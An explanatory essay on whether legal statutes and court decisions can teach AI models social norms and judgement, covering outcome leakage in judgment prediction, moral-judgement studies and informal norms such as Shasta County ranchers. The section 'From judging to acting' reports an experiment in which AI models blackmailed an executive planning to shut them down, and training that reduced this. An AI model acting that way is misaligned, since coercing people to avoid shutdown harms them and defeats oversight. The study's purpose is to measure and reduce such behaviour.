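| Freedom of thought and religion | Respect the right | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
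| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Of seven human readers, most thought each of these rewrites largely kept the original meaning. But the first three replace a duty to support something with a ban on attacking it, and almost any reply about a recipe complies with the ban. Some of the new agreement therefore comes from the rules being less demanding.

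When He and colleagues used prompting instead of reinforcement learning, the smaller model sometimes lost a rule's meaning altogether. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every reply include a song or rhyme promoting good behaviour. Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, so the measure of success could not detect the mistake.

He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern about judges who ask a chatbot what a word in a legal text ordinarily means. The chatbot may give one confident definition and leave out the competing reading that the dispute is about.

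Models' disagreements are also only a rough guide to people's. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), American adults judged whether 20 university speech policies allowed the conduct in 20 real campus controversies. Each policy had 30 raters, split evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The researchers then had a language model play a range of people in place of the human raters. The resulting ranking of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Asking a model directly how vague each policy was gave a much weaker match.

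Models may also be better at some kinds of legal reading than others. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) tested whether four models could recognise the methods Germany's Federal Constitutional Court uses to interpret law. The models' average F1 score was 82.9 out of 100 for arguments based on a provision's wording, but 58.4 for arguments based on its place among other provisions. He and colleagues tested one rule at a time, so their models never had to read one rule in light of another, as readers of statutes often must.

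### What this asks of a legal dataset

The fourteen articles that Delage and colleagues used would fit on a few pages, so a developer who supplies law at the time of use has little need for a collection the size of Pile of Law. The developer needs text that is current and complete, and software that can find the right part of it. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *COLD French Law* comes closer to meeting these needs. It contains more than 800,000 separate articles from an official database that a program identified as currently in force in France, with machine translations into English. In the lab's 2023 experiment, *Open French Law RAG*, software searched this collection for each legal question and gave a language model the articles it found.

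Disputes about past events may fall under an older version of the law, so current law alone is not enough. Each article needs the dates on which it took effect and ceased to apply. ChatGPT-5.1 did far better on amended German statutes when given the version in force on the relevant date.

The dataset also needs links between articles. Article 226-13 makes it a crime to reveal a professional secret, but Article 226-14 lifts the ban where another law requires or permits disclosure. France's public health code, for example, lets doctors tell close relatives about a serious illness unless the patient objects. A model given only Article 226-13 might refuse to tell a patient's sister anything. The only article on discrimination that Delage and colleagues supplied defines the term, and the next article lists the acts that are crimes, such as refusing to hire someone. The articles would also need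 links to court decisions that settle the meaning of disputed words.

Finding the right article becomes much harder as the collection grows. Delage and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the articles themselves. In the PrivaCI-Bench tests, two of the three small models did worse on the GDPR cases when software looked up the clause for them. Li and colleagues' ContextLens procedure avoids the search by asking the model predetermined questions, but someone has to write those questions for every law.

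Speed is another limit. With Statutory AI, Gemini took an average of 44 seconds per request, less than half as long as four rounds with Anthropic's principles but too long for an employer waiting on the telephone. Delage and colleagues suggest that future work could fine-tune models on the rewritten answers, as Anthropic did in 2022. Such a model could answer immediately, but the developer would have to retrain it whenever the law changed.

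## Whether models learn judgement or legal language

Suppose a hospital trains a model on court decisions about medical confidentiality and wants to know what the training achieved. The model may be able to write a convincing judgment about a clerk who disclosed a patient's diagnosis. It may correctly predict that the patient won the case. It may also judge sensibly whether a clerk can answer a caller's question in a situation no court has considered. If the hospital has the model run the switchboard, it may keep patients' diagnoses confidential.

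A model can have any one of these abilities without the others. A journalist who has covered the courts for years can often guess the winner from the first page of a judgment, but would not necessarily make a good judge. Researchers know much more about how well models write and predict decisions than about how they judge new facts or how they behave, because published decisions provide the answers needed to test writing and prediction.

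### What extra legal text improves

Until 2021, researchers who gave language models extra training on legal text had found little benefit. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) suspected the tests were too easy and built a harder one, CaseHOLD. They took 53,137 passages from Harvard's scanned court decisions in which a judge cites a case, and hid the judge's bracketed note of what the cited case held. The model had to pick the right note from five options, four of which described other cases in similar language.

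They then trained Google's BERT on more than three million American decisions and compared it with a copy trained for as long on Wikipedia. They also trained a third version from scratch on the decisions, using a vocabulary drawn from legal text. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | Wikipedia | Court decisions | Court decisions, legal vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a sentence that overrules a case | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.4 |
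| Spotting unfair terms in online contracts | 77.3 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| Choosing the right holding (CaseHOLD) | 62.3 | 68.0 | 69.5 |

Legal pretraining helped on CaseHOLD. The advantage was largest, at nearly 18 points, when the models had only one example question to learn from. Pretraining made little difference elsewhere, because overruling sentences are easy to spot when judges announce them, as they usually do, and online contracts read very differently from court opinions.

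These results are consistent with a model that has become familiar with how judges write. One question's passage concerns a restaurant name that might mislead customers, and only one of the five options mentions a confusingly similar name. A model can choose that option without assessing whether customers were misled. A law student scored 94% on an early version of the test.

A year later, Pile of Law's own model did not clearly beat smaller legal models. In *LawInstruct*, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) then compared further pretraining on legal text with fine-tuning on legal tasks. They turned 58 legal datasets into 12 million examples, each with an instruction and an answer, and used them to fine-tune four sizes of Google's Flan-T5. They first pretrained some copies further on the English part of MultiLegalPile. The table shows how the second-largest model, with about three billion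 parameters, scored on the LegalBench reasoning tasks.

| Kind of task | Original model | After fine-tuning | After legal pretraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting the legal issue | 53.5 | 65.7 | 60.3 |
| Recalling the rule | 32.1 | 45.1 | 44.3 |
| Applying the rule to facts | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Interpreting a text | 58.7 | 61.7 | 57.3 |
| Understanding legal argument | 59.6 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
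| Average | 50.1 | 58.1 | 55.9 |

Fine-tuning improved scores on all five kinds of task, but by 13 points for recalling rules and by less than 3 for applying them, the kind closest to a judge's work. Scores varied widely within each category, so the pattern is only suggestive. The extra pretraining helped only the smallest model.

The largest model appeared to gain the most from fine-tuning, rising from 31.3 to 59.6. However, LegalBench had already reported a score of 60.1 for the same model with no legal training. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that their starting figure differs greatly from the published one, so fine-tuning may only have recovered ability that their setup had failed to show.

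The Taiwanese experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which continued pretraining on local law barely raised exam scores, also included essay answers to 40 criminal-law questions from the bar and judicial exams. Each answer had to identify the legal issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and give a result. GPT-4o scored the answers against reference answers.

Chen and colleagues did not report essay scores for the model with the extra pretraining, but they did for two general models before and after fine-tuning on legal tasks. Mistral-Nemo's score on the multiple-choice exam rose from 27.2% to 37.8%, while its essay score fell from 74.3 to 62.0. Llama 3 8B did slightly worse on the multiple-choice exam after fine-tuning, and its essay score fell from 68.3 to 51.4. They suspect that fine-tuning may have improved Llama's legal prose while weakening general skills that tests require.

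### Writing that looks like a judgment

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how several language models did on the exam required to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. To non-experts, some of GPT-4.1's rulings seemed professionally drafted. The model was also more than 97% accurate at extracting formal details such as dates and parties.

The examiners rated the substance much lower. Across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72%, but legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. Current models reason much better than those of 2025, so the exact figures are probably out of date. But the exam shows that readers who aren't lawyers can't infer sound reasoning from an authentic style, and they may be the ones who rely on the ruling.

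### Predicting what a court decided

Many researchers have trained models to predict the outcome of a case from its facts. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) discusses a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, who did the review, found that only 12 of the papers (7%) did so. Most of the others gave the model text from the final judgment, which often included the verdict. Accuracy was much lower in the papers that made real predictions.

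Even with the verdict deleted, a judgment's account of the facts can give away who won, because judges normally write it after reaching a decision. This is called outcome leakage. If a patient loses a confidentiality case, for example, the judgment may say that the patient "failed to establish" what a clerk told an employer. A model can learn that "failed to establish" means defeat without learning anything about confidentiality.

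A better approach is to train on documents written before the decision. Medvedeva and colleagues tried this in 2021 with cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and the scores fell. Some of the fall may have occurred because early documents can lack information that later influenced the judges.

### The Employment Tribunal study

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much leakage helps a model. They used 13,253 decisions from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One decision often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so they separated the decisions into 33,158 claims. Workers won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The remaining 11.7% had another result, such as an order to submit more evidence.

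For each claim, the models saw a few words naming it, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, usually about 80 words long. A language model had written the summaries for an earlier project, with instructions to leave out the outcome. Another language model, DeepSeek, read the judgments and labelled the outcomes of 32,030 claims for training. A human expert labelled the other 1,128 from the full judgments, and the researchers tested the models on these. No decision had claims in both the training and test sets.

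One of the simplest models was the most informative. It used only 5,000 three-word phrases and learned how strongly each one predicted a win, a loss or another result. Its Macro-F1 was 62.3 out of 100, compared with about 51 for two PhD students in employment law who worked from the same summaries.

The researchers then checked in two ways whether the text gave away the outcome. At least one human reader thought it did in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, and all but one of the main trained models did better on those claims. DeepSeek also sorted the 5,000 phrases and flagged 200 (4%) as revealing the outcome, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers used this list in three experiments.

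| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test claims only | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Model trained on only the 200 phrases | 56.1 |
| Two legal experts | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, after seeing five examples | 54 |
| DeepSeek, with no examples | 47 |

A model that knew only 200 phrases therefore beat the experts without exercising legal judgement. The result shows a weakness in the test more than in the experts, who had an 80-word summary instead of the evidence and had not read thousands of similar summaries.

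Watson and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the retrained model lost less than one point. They conclude that researchers can still use published decisions if they check them for leakage. But that conclusion depends on how well DeepSeek sorted the phrases. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 of them and agreed with each other on 73%. The professor agreed with DeepSeek on 53%, and the PhD candidate on 67%. The list therefore probably missed many revealing phrases, which the retrained model could still use. Removing "claimant failed to", for example, might leave "failed to establish" in place.

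The list may also include phrases that don't leak the judge's decision. "Unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicted a win, but it is part of the usual name for a claim over unpaid wages. Workers may win those claims more often, and a lawyer could properly take that into account before a hearing. The 56.1 therefore probably reflects both leakage and a legitimate clue.

Even a real forecast of a court's decision doesn't have to involve the merits of the case. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil lawsuits in US federal trial courts, where cases go to judges at random. The judge's biography and the cases the judge had cited early in their career both helped predict the outcome. A model trained to make such forecasts would learn more about judges than about right and wrong, and a model with perfect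 judgement would still sometimes predict the wrong outcome.

### Judging new facts

Nay, who made the early case for teaching AI systems norms from law, tried to build a test of judgement from court decisions. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) deals with fiduciary duty, the obligation of people such as trustees to put someone else's interests before their own. Nay started with more than 18,000 American opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of this duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, divided each opinion into steps that described a situation, what someone did, and whether the court saw the action as positive or negative or was unsure.

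About 500 opinions remained after a check for relevance. Nay then hid the court's view and asked three models what it was. The 2020 model got 27% right, text-davinci-002 got 73%, and text-davinci-003 got 78%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. The 2020 model could score lower because it was allowed to answer "unsure", which never counted as correct.

Nay presented the results as provisional, and paralegals were still checking the data. The example Nay printed, about a bank's pension plan, shows why the data needed checking. One step states that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", which gives away the answer, as the tribunal phrases do. Other steps begin with the plaintiffs' allegations, so a "negative" label may reflect an accusation the court had not yet ruled on. The top-scoring model had also written the questions.

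New cases can also be easy because they resemble old ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, trained models on short descriptions of everyday conduct. In one task, a small BERT model had to name the moral value at stake. In some versions, it learned the training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 210,000 helped little or not at all. On an ordinary language task, deciding whether a film review is favourable, more examples brought the model close to a perfect score.

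Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. Favourable reviews tend to share vocabulary, but descriptions of conduct that violates the same value may not. In their data, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding cannabis use from one's mother both count as disrespect for authority. They conclude that this kind of training helps mainly when new situations resemble those in the training set. A model trained on hospital cases might likewise fail to recognise that a school secretary who reads out a pupil's counselling notes has done much the same thing as the clerk.

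### Comparisons with judges and the public

Researchers can avoid the problems with court labels by inventing a case and changing one element at a time. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's rulings, like those of law students, depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked.

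Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same rigidity in similar experiments. They largely ignored whether the result was just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice. Human participants, including judges, balanced the two.

These results suggest that models can apply a rule to facts they haven't seen, which is more than the prediction studies show. Whether this makes them better judges is disputed. According to a newspaper column reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result shows either how fallible human judges are or how wise they are. Rigidity is a defect in a model meant to absorb social norms. Suppose a clerk breaks the confidentiality rule to help a dying patient's estranged son reach the ward in time. Most people would think the clerk's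 reason matters, and a human judge would probably find some way to take it into account.

On the legal questions in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the average answer. GPT-4.1 missed that average by 19.7 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 22.9. On this measure, asking one of these models what people think was about as informative as asking one person at random.

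An experiment at Google DeepMind, which did not use legal text, suggests that practice at giving good reasons, as judges do, does not improve a model's verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 moral dilemmas from classic literature and had a small Gemma model argue each one from five ethical viewpoints. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. Its preferences matched those of human raters well where the humans had a clear favourite.

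The model learned to write like someone giving a verdict, using "must" and "should" much more and "because" less. It also became more consistent on ambiguous dilemmas, where swapping the order of the two options changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. But its accuracy at matching fables with their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, and it accepted a user's slanted account of events more often. A model could therefore learn the firm tone of a court without getting better at deciding cases.

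### From judging to acting

None of these tests shows what a model does when it has a job to do and a reason to break the rules. In 2025, Anthropic tested this with invented scenarios. In one, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies tried to blackmail the executive. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

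Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company tried to train this behaviour away in the full technical report, *Teaching Claude Why*. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three scenarios. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not misbehave, and fine-tuned it on them. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

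They then had the model write new responses to the same kind of scenario, with added instructions that encouraged it to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The resulting responses explained why the model would not, for example, falsify a rival's performance data. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

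But training on the scenarios brought no improvement on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on similar scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

Training on another dataset generalised much better. In it, a user facing the dilemma asks for advice, for example on how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution but never has to act. This dataset reduced misbehaviour about as much as the largest set of scenarios, at one twenty-eighth the size, and produced the best overall result on the broader assessment.

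The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each one and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs, hardly less often than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The models that remembered the documents best also tended to behave best, which suggests that they had done more than memorise them. However, models still described Claude's beliefs differently from their own. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents about different sets of principles.

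Anthropic's experiments involved no statutes or court decisions, and they tested only the company's own models on a limited set of scenarios. They are still relevant to legal data, because court decisions contain reasons as well as verdicts. GoldCoin's models also did better when their training stories included worked steps, whereas the reinforcement learning in Context Reasoner rewarded only the verdict. But the useful data in Anthropic's experiments contained explanations of what to do next, while a judge explains whether someone is liable for what they have already done. A developer could probably get closer to Anthropic's data by rewriting decisions as advice. For example, the clerk could ask a colleague what to tell the employer, and the colleague could answer with the court's reasons.

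### Tests that separate judgement from wording

A model could score well on decided cases through memory, leaked outcomes, familiar phrases or sound judgement. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the hospital case in ways that affect each one differently.

| Change to the hospital case | What good judgement predicts | What reliance on wording or memory predicts |
|---|---|---|
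| Use a similar case decided after the model's training ended | About the same accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| The clerk reveals the floor number, not the diagnosis | A different verdict | The same verdict, since most of the words are the same |
| A new law lets hospitals tell employers | A different answer about what is legal | The same answer |
| The patient tells the story in a text message to a friend | The same verdict | Possibly a different verdict |

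Researchers usually guard against memorisation by testing models on cases that are newer than their training data. Kapoor and colleagues describe how the original GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems published before its training data ended and none of ten newer ones. Newer court cases would still have to come with documents from before the decision, or the outcome would leak as it did in the tribunal summaries. They would also mostly be disputes that the two sides could not settle, so a mediocre score might only mean that the cases were close.

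Changing one fact in a case gives a clearer answer because the researcher knows which verdict should follow. A fair test would give credit only if the model judged both the original and the changed case correctly, since a model that always answers "unlawful" would get one of them right. The hard part is choosing facts whose legal effect is certain.

Researchers can test whether a model is using the law it was given by changing the rule, as Sadhu and colleagues did with their compliance cases. But a model might reasonably judge a disclosure wrong even under a rule that lets hospitals tell employers everything, so researchers should ask separately whether the disclosure is legal and whether it is right. If changing the rule changes the model's legal answer but not its moral one, the model can distinguish law from morality, which matters if it has learned its norms from legal text.

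A test in plain speech is probably the hardest to build from existing records. Workers describe their disputes in the tribunal's claim forms before anyone has ruled on them, but Watson and colleagues note that these forms are largely closed to researchers. Researchers could ask volunteers who don't know the outcomes to retell decided cases. A language model could retell them more cheaply, but the Employment Tribunal summaries show that it can carry over the judge's wording.

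A verdict should also stay the same when something unrelated to the merits of the case changes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) tests this by having models of differing ability act as advocates. 20 models or configurations of models act as judges, all with the same prompts, and name the party that should win. If a party wins only when it has the better advocate, the judge is responding more to the quality of the argument than to the case.

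A test of a model's conduct would have to look less like a test. For example, the model could run a hospital switchboard, with a patient's record open and callers waiting. Nobody would have mentioned confidentiality to it. The patient's employer would call and politely ask when the patient is likely to return to work. Researchers would check what the model told the employer and whether it gave the next caller the floor number they were entitled to.

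## Norms that legal text leaves out

Most people would think badly of a neighbour who drove the patient home, noticed the diagnosis on a hospital letter and mentioned it to three people on the street. The Privacy Rule doesn't cover the neighbour, just as it doesn't cover the workmate who gossiped in the canteen. The French article on professional secrecy that Delage and colleagues gave their models wouldn't apply either, because the neighbour didn't learn the secret through a job or assignment.

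Many disputes leave no published decision because the parties settle or never sue. In most American states, the patient would probably have no legal claim over the neighbour's gossip, so collecting more court records would not help.

### Where law and common opinion differ

An act can be lawful yet widely condemned. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the owner of a strip mine urged a visitor to jump into a trench full of water, then watched him drown. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that merely seeing the visitor in danger gave the owner a moral duty to attempt a rescue but not a legal one. Most American states still follow that rule. In France, failing to help a person in danger when it is safe to do so can lead to up to five years in prison.

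An act can also be unlawful and widely accepted. Until early 2025, New York City prohibited pedestrians from crossing against the light, but New Yorkers constantly did so in front of police officers. A model would have learned the ban from the city's traffic rules, but not how little people cared about it, because an officer who ignores a pedestrian creates no record.

Finally, much of ordinary life has no law about it. No statute requires people to visit a friend in hospital or to thank the nurse, and courts have had no reason to discuss whether they should.

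Court decisions are somewhat better than statutes at recording these differences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that opinions contain much more information than the decision needs. In *Yania*, for example, the judges mentioned a moral norm while declining to enforce it. Where legal text doesn't mention some conduct, a model cannot tell whether people approve of it, consider it too trivial for a court, or deal with it themselves.

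### The ranchers of Shasta County

The best-known study of how people settle disputes themselves is *Order without Law* (1991), by the American legal scholar Robert Ellickson. He set out to test a 1960 argument by the economist Ronald Coase, who used the example of a rancher whose cattle eat a farmer's crops. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would reach the same efficient arrangement whether or not the law made the rancher pay, and the law would affect only who paid whom.

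Shasta County, in northern California, suited the test because its liability rule varied from place to place. Most of the county was open range, where ranchers were generally not liable when their cattle strayed onto unfenced land and damaged it. In closed range, ranchers were liable even if they had not been careless. County officials could change an area from open to closed, and did so for one district in 1973.

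Ellickson interviewed ranchers, other landowners and officials, and found that the legal rule made almost no difference to how neighbours settled disputes over stray animals. Few of them knew the rule accurately. Nearly everyone believed the owner of an animal was responsible for what it did, on both open and closed range. Someone who found a stray cow would phone the owner, and might feed it for days without asking for money. The owner was expected to apologise, collect the animal promptly and offer to repair any damage.

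Neighbours put up with small losses because they expected to cause some themselves. They kept a rough mental account of favours and usually paid in kind, since offering cash seemed unfriendly. If an owner kept letting cattle stray, people gossiped about it. If that failed, some threatened to injure or kill the animals, which would usually have been illegal. People rarely went to a lawyer over stray cattle, and neighbours disapproved of it.

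California's statute generally made neighbours share the cost of a boundary fence equally, but ranchers in Shasta County tended to share it according to how many animals each side kept.

These informal norms had no official wording or date of adoption, and the neighbours who followed them also enforced them. A legal corpus would include the fence statute, the ordinance that closed the range in 1973 and perhaps a few lawsuits over cars that had hit cattle. Motorists and ranchers turned to insurers and lawyers over these collisions, probably because they were often strangers who would not meet again. A model trained on those documents could give an open-range rancher the legally correct advice that no payment was due for a trampled garden, but a rancher who acted on it would have offended neighbours throughout the valley.

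Ellickson's study covers one rural county around 1980 and depends largely on what residents told him. But the sociologist of law Stewart Macaulay had found something similar in 1963 among Wisconsin businesses, whose managers often settled disputes without looking at the contract. Ellickson argues that close-knit groups develop norms that benefit their members in everyday dealings, which leaves open how those norms treat outsiders.

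People do not always want a court to apply their informal norms. In a 1996 study of arbitration in the American grain trade, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found that arbitrators enforced written terms strictly, although traders often made allowances for one another while business was going well. Bernstein argued that traders wanted flexibility during a relationship and strict rules once it had broken down. A model that blended the flexible and strict norms would misjudge both situations.

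### How often the verdicts differ

Americans do not generally equate law with morality. In a YouGov poll of 2,000 adults in November 2022, 52% said that something illegal is not necessarily immoral, and 29% disagreed. And 54% said that immorality alone does not justify a ban, while 26% disagreed. The questions were about general principles, which people may apply differently to particular acts.

A better test is to have people judge the same act both morally and legally. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska asked 1,717 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about nine lies told in business negotiations. Participants said whether each lie was immoral and whether the deceived party should have the right to cancel the contract.

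For some lies, people's moral judgments were close to their views on whether the other party should be able to cancel the contract. In every sample, people mostly condemned a seller who lied about how well a machine worked, and most would let the buyer cancel. They mostly accepted a buyer who lied about the highest price they would pay, and only 7% to 12% would let the seller cancel. Sellers' lies about a rival offer or a stock shortage fell between these cases, and significantly more people called them immoral than would let the buyer cancel.

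The gap was significant for seven of the nine lies in both German samples, five in the Italian sample and three in the American one. People who rated their own moral standards as high answered "immoral, but no right to cancel" 22% of the time, versus 15% for those who rated them as low. High standards therefore did not simply make people want more legal remedies.

Jung and colleagues asked participants what the law should do, not what it does. Under the prevailing strict reading of Germany's Civil Code, all nine lies would allow the deceived party to cancel the contract. A model that learned about honesty from that code would be much stricter about bluffing over price than the German participants were. An equivalent test would be easy to run on a model, since the scenarios are short and published.

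### Collections of everyday norms

Researchers have also collected informal norms directly. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started with 104,000 one-sentence situations, taken mainly from Reddit posts, an advice column and short stories. Paid workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They then labelled the action in each rule for how good or bad it was, how many people would agree, and how much social pressure the workers felt about it.

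They also labelled the action's legality as illegal, legal, or "depends/tolerated", which means generally illegal but often unenforced, such as using a phone while driving. Together, the labels make it possible to count actions that people consider bad but legal, or illegal but acceptable. Forbes and colleagues plot the labels against one another but do not report those counts.

Their tests of the models give a rough idea of how seldom law enters into these rules. A randomly chosen action had the legality label they were looking for 74% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance if about 85% of the actions shared one label, presumably "legal".

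The labels are also an imperfect measure of law, because the workers were not lawyers and answered for wherever they lived. Their moral views may also have influenced their answers, since Flanagan and de Almeida found in *Lawful, but Not Really* that many people say conduct banned by an immoral statute is not truly illegal. Of the 137 workers, 89% were white and nearly all had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

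The collection includes norms that a court would leave out. One situation, in which someone punches a friend who stole from them, has four rules from the workers. Criminal law covers two of them, that people should not injure others and that they should not steal. The other two are that it is bad to betray a friend and that it is OK to want revenge. A judgment on the punch might mention the betrayal as background, but the court would not have to decide whether it was wrong.

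A year later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million such judgments. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Delphi matched people's verdicts on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison favoured Delphi because the examples came from the same collection as its training data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi was biased and inconsistent.

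They concluded that developers have to teach models morality explicitly, because training on web text had not been enough for GPT-3. That conclusion has not held up well. General-purpose chat models now often agree closely with people on everyday moral questions without being trained on a special moral textbook, according to research cited by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*.

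AI models' verdicts on social conflicts can change with the way the conflict is described. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models from 2024 and 2025 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. When the researchers changed a trivial detail, such as the weather, or added or removed a sentence, 7.5% of the verdicts changed, little more than when the models judged the same post again. When they retold the same events from another point of view, 24.3% changed.

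The form of the question mattered even more. Two structured versions, which differed in where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict, gave the same result only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers added a version in which the model simply replied to the post, all three matched in 35.7% of cases. Some of that drop may come from sorting free-form replies into categories, because two people sorting them agreed on only 66.1% of the replies.

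Court procedure partly corrects for one-sided accounts, because both sides tell the story and the judge has to answer a defined question about it. Reddit posts cover far more of daily life than court decisions do, but each one gives a single person's version, and a model trained on them may learn to side with whoever tells the story well.

### Open standards as a bridge

Defenders of legal text can reply that law takes in informal norms through deliberately vague standards. Negligence law asks what a reasonable person would have done. Contract law in many countries requires good faith, which American commercial law defines partly as observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Members of the public often apply these standards as jurors. On this view, a court would not need a rule about how quickly a shop must mop up a spill, because jurors would use their own sense of how shops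 ought to behave.

Judges have disagreed about how closely reasonable conduct must follow ordinary conduct. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Tugs did not yet generally carry radios, but the appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence but "strictly it is never its measure".

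Hand later put the idea into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Suppose that a written script for the hospital's switchboard would cost $2,000, and that without it there is a one in ten chance of a disclosure that does $50,000 of damage. The expected harm is $5,000, so the hospital should have bought the script.

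Ordinary people seem to care more about whether a precaution was customary than about whether its benefits outweighed its cost, although textbooks usually give these considerations the opposite priority. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments with language models in place of human participants, making nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a fresh session, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The models put custom ahead of costs and benefits, as the original participants had. They were better at identifying which factors mattered to people than at estimating how much each one mattered.

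If jurors reason the same way, informal norms influence verdicts. But most of this influence is not recorded in text a developer could use, because American juries normally return verdicts without reasons. On appeal, judges usually ask only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, and a finding that it could have does not establish what a careful person would do.

Judges explain more when they decide the question themselves instead of leaving it to a jury, but they do this mainly in extreme cases. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television commercial had advertised in exchange for Pepsi points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. A model could apply that ruling to other absurd advertisements, but it would learn little about ones that are only misleading.

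In 1927, Justice Holmes tried to make the standard of reasonable care more specific, writing for the US Supreme Court that a driver who cannot see whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In 1934, Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, since a train might arrive before the driver was back at the wheel. The Court limited Holmes's rule and returned the question to juries. English judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury and give reasons, so a British corpus probably contains more usable statements about reasonable conduct than an American one. These are still rulings on particular facts, and a model would have to generalise from them.

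### What models consider reasonable

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) tests what models have absorbed by putting 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 500 people and 26 models. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal one. The models estimated only the reasonable amount, 20 times for each question.

Model answers usually fell within the range of human ones, but their distributions differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions. Model answers also varied much less than human ones. Nearly all of the models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. The table shows the median answers to six questions on which the groups differed.

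| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
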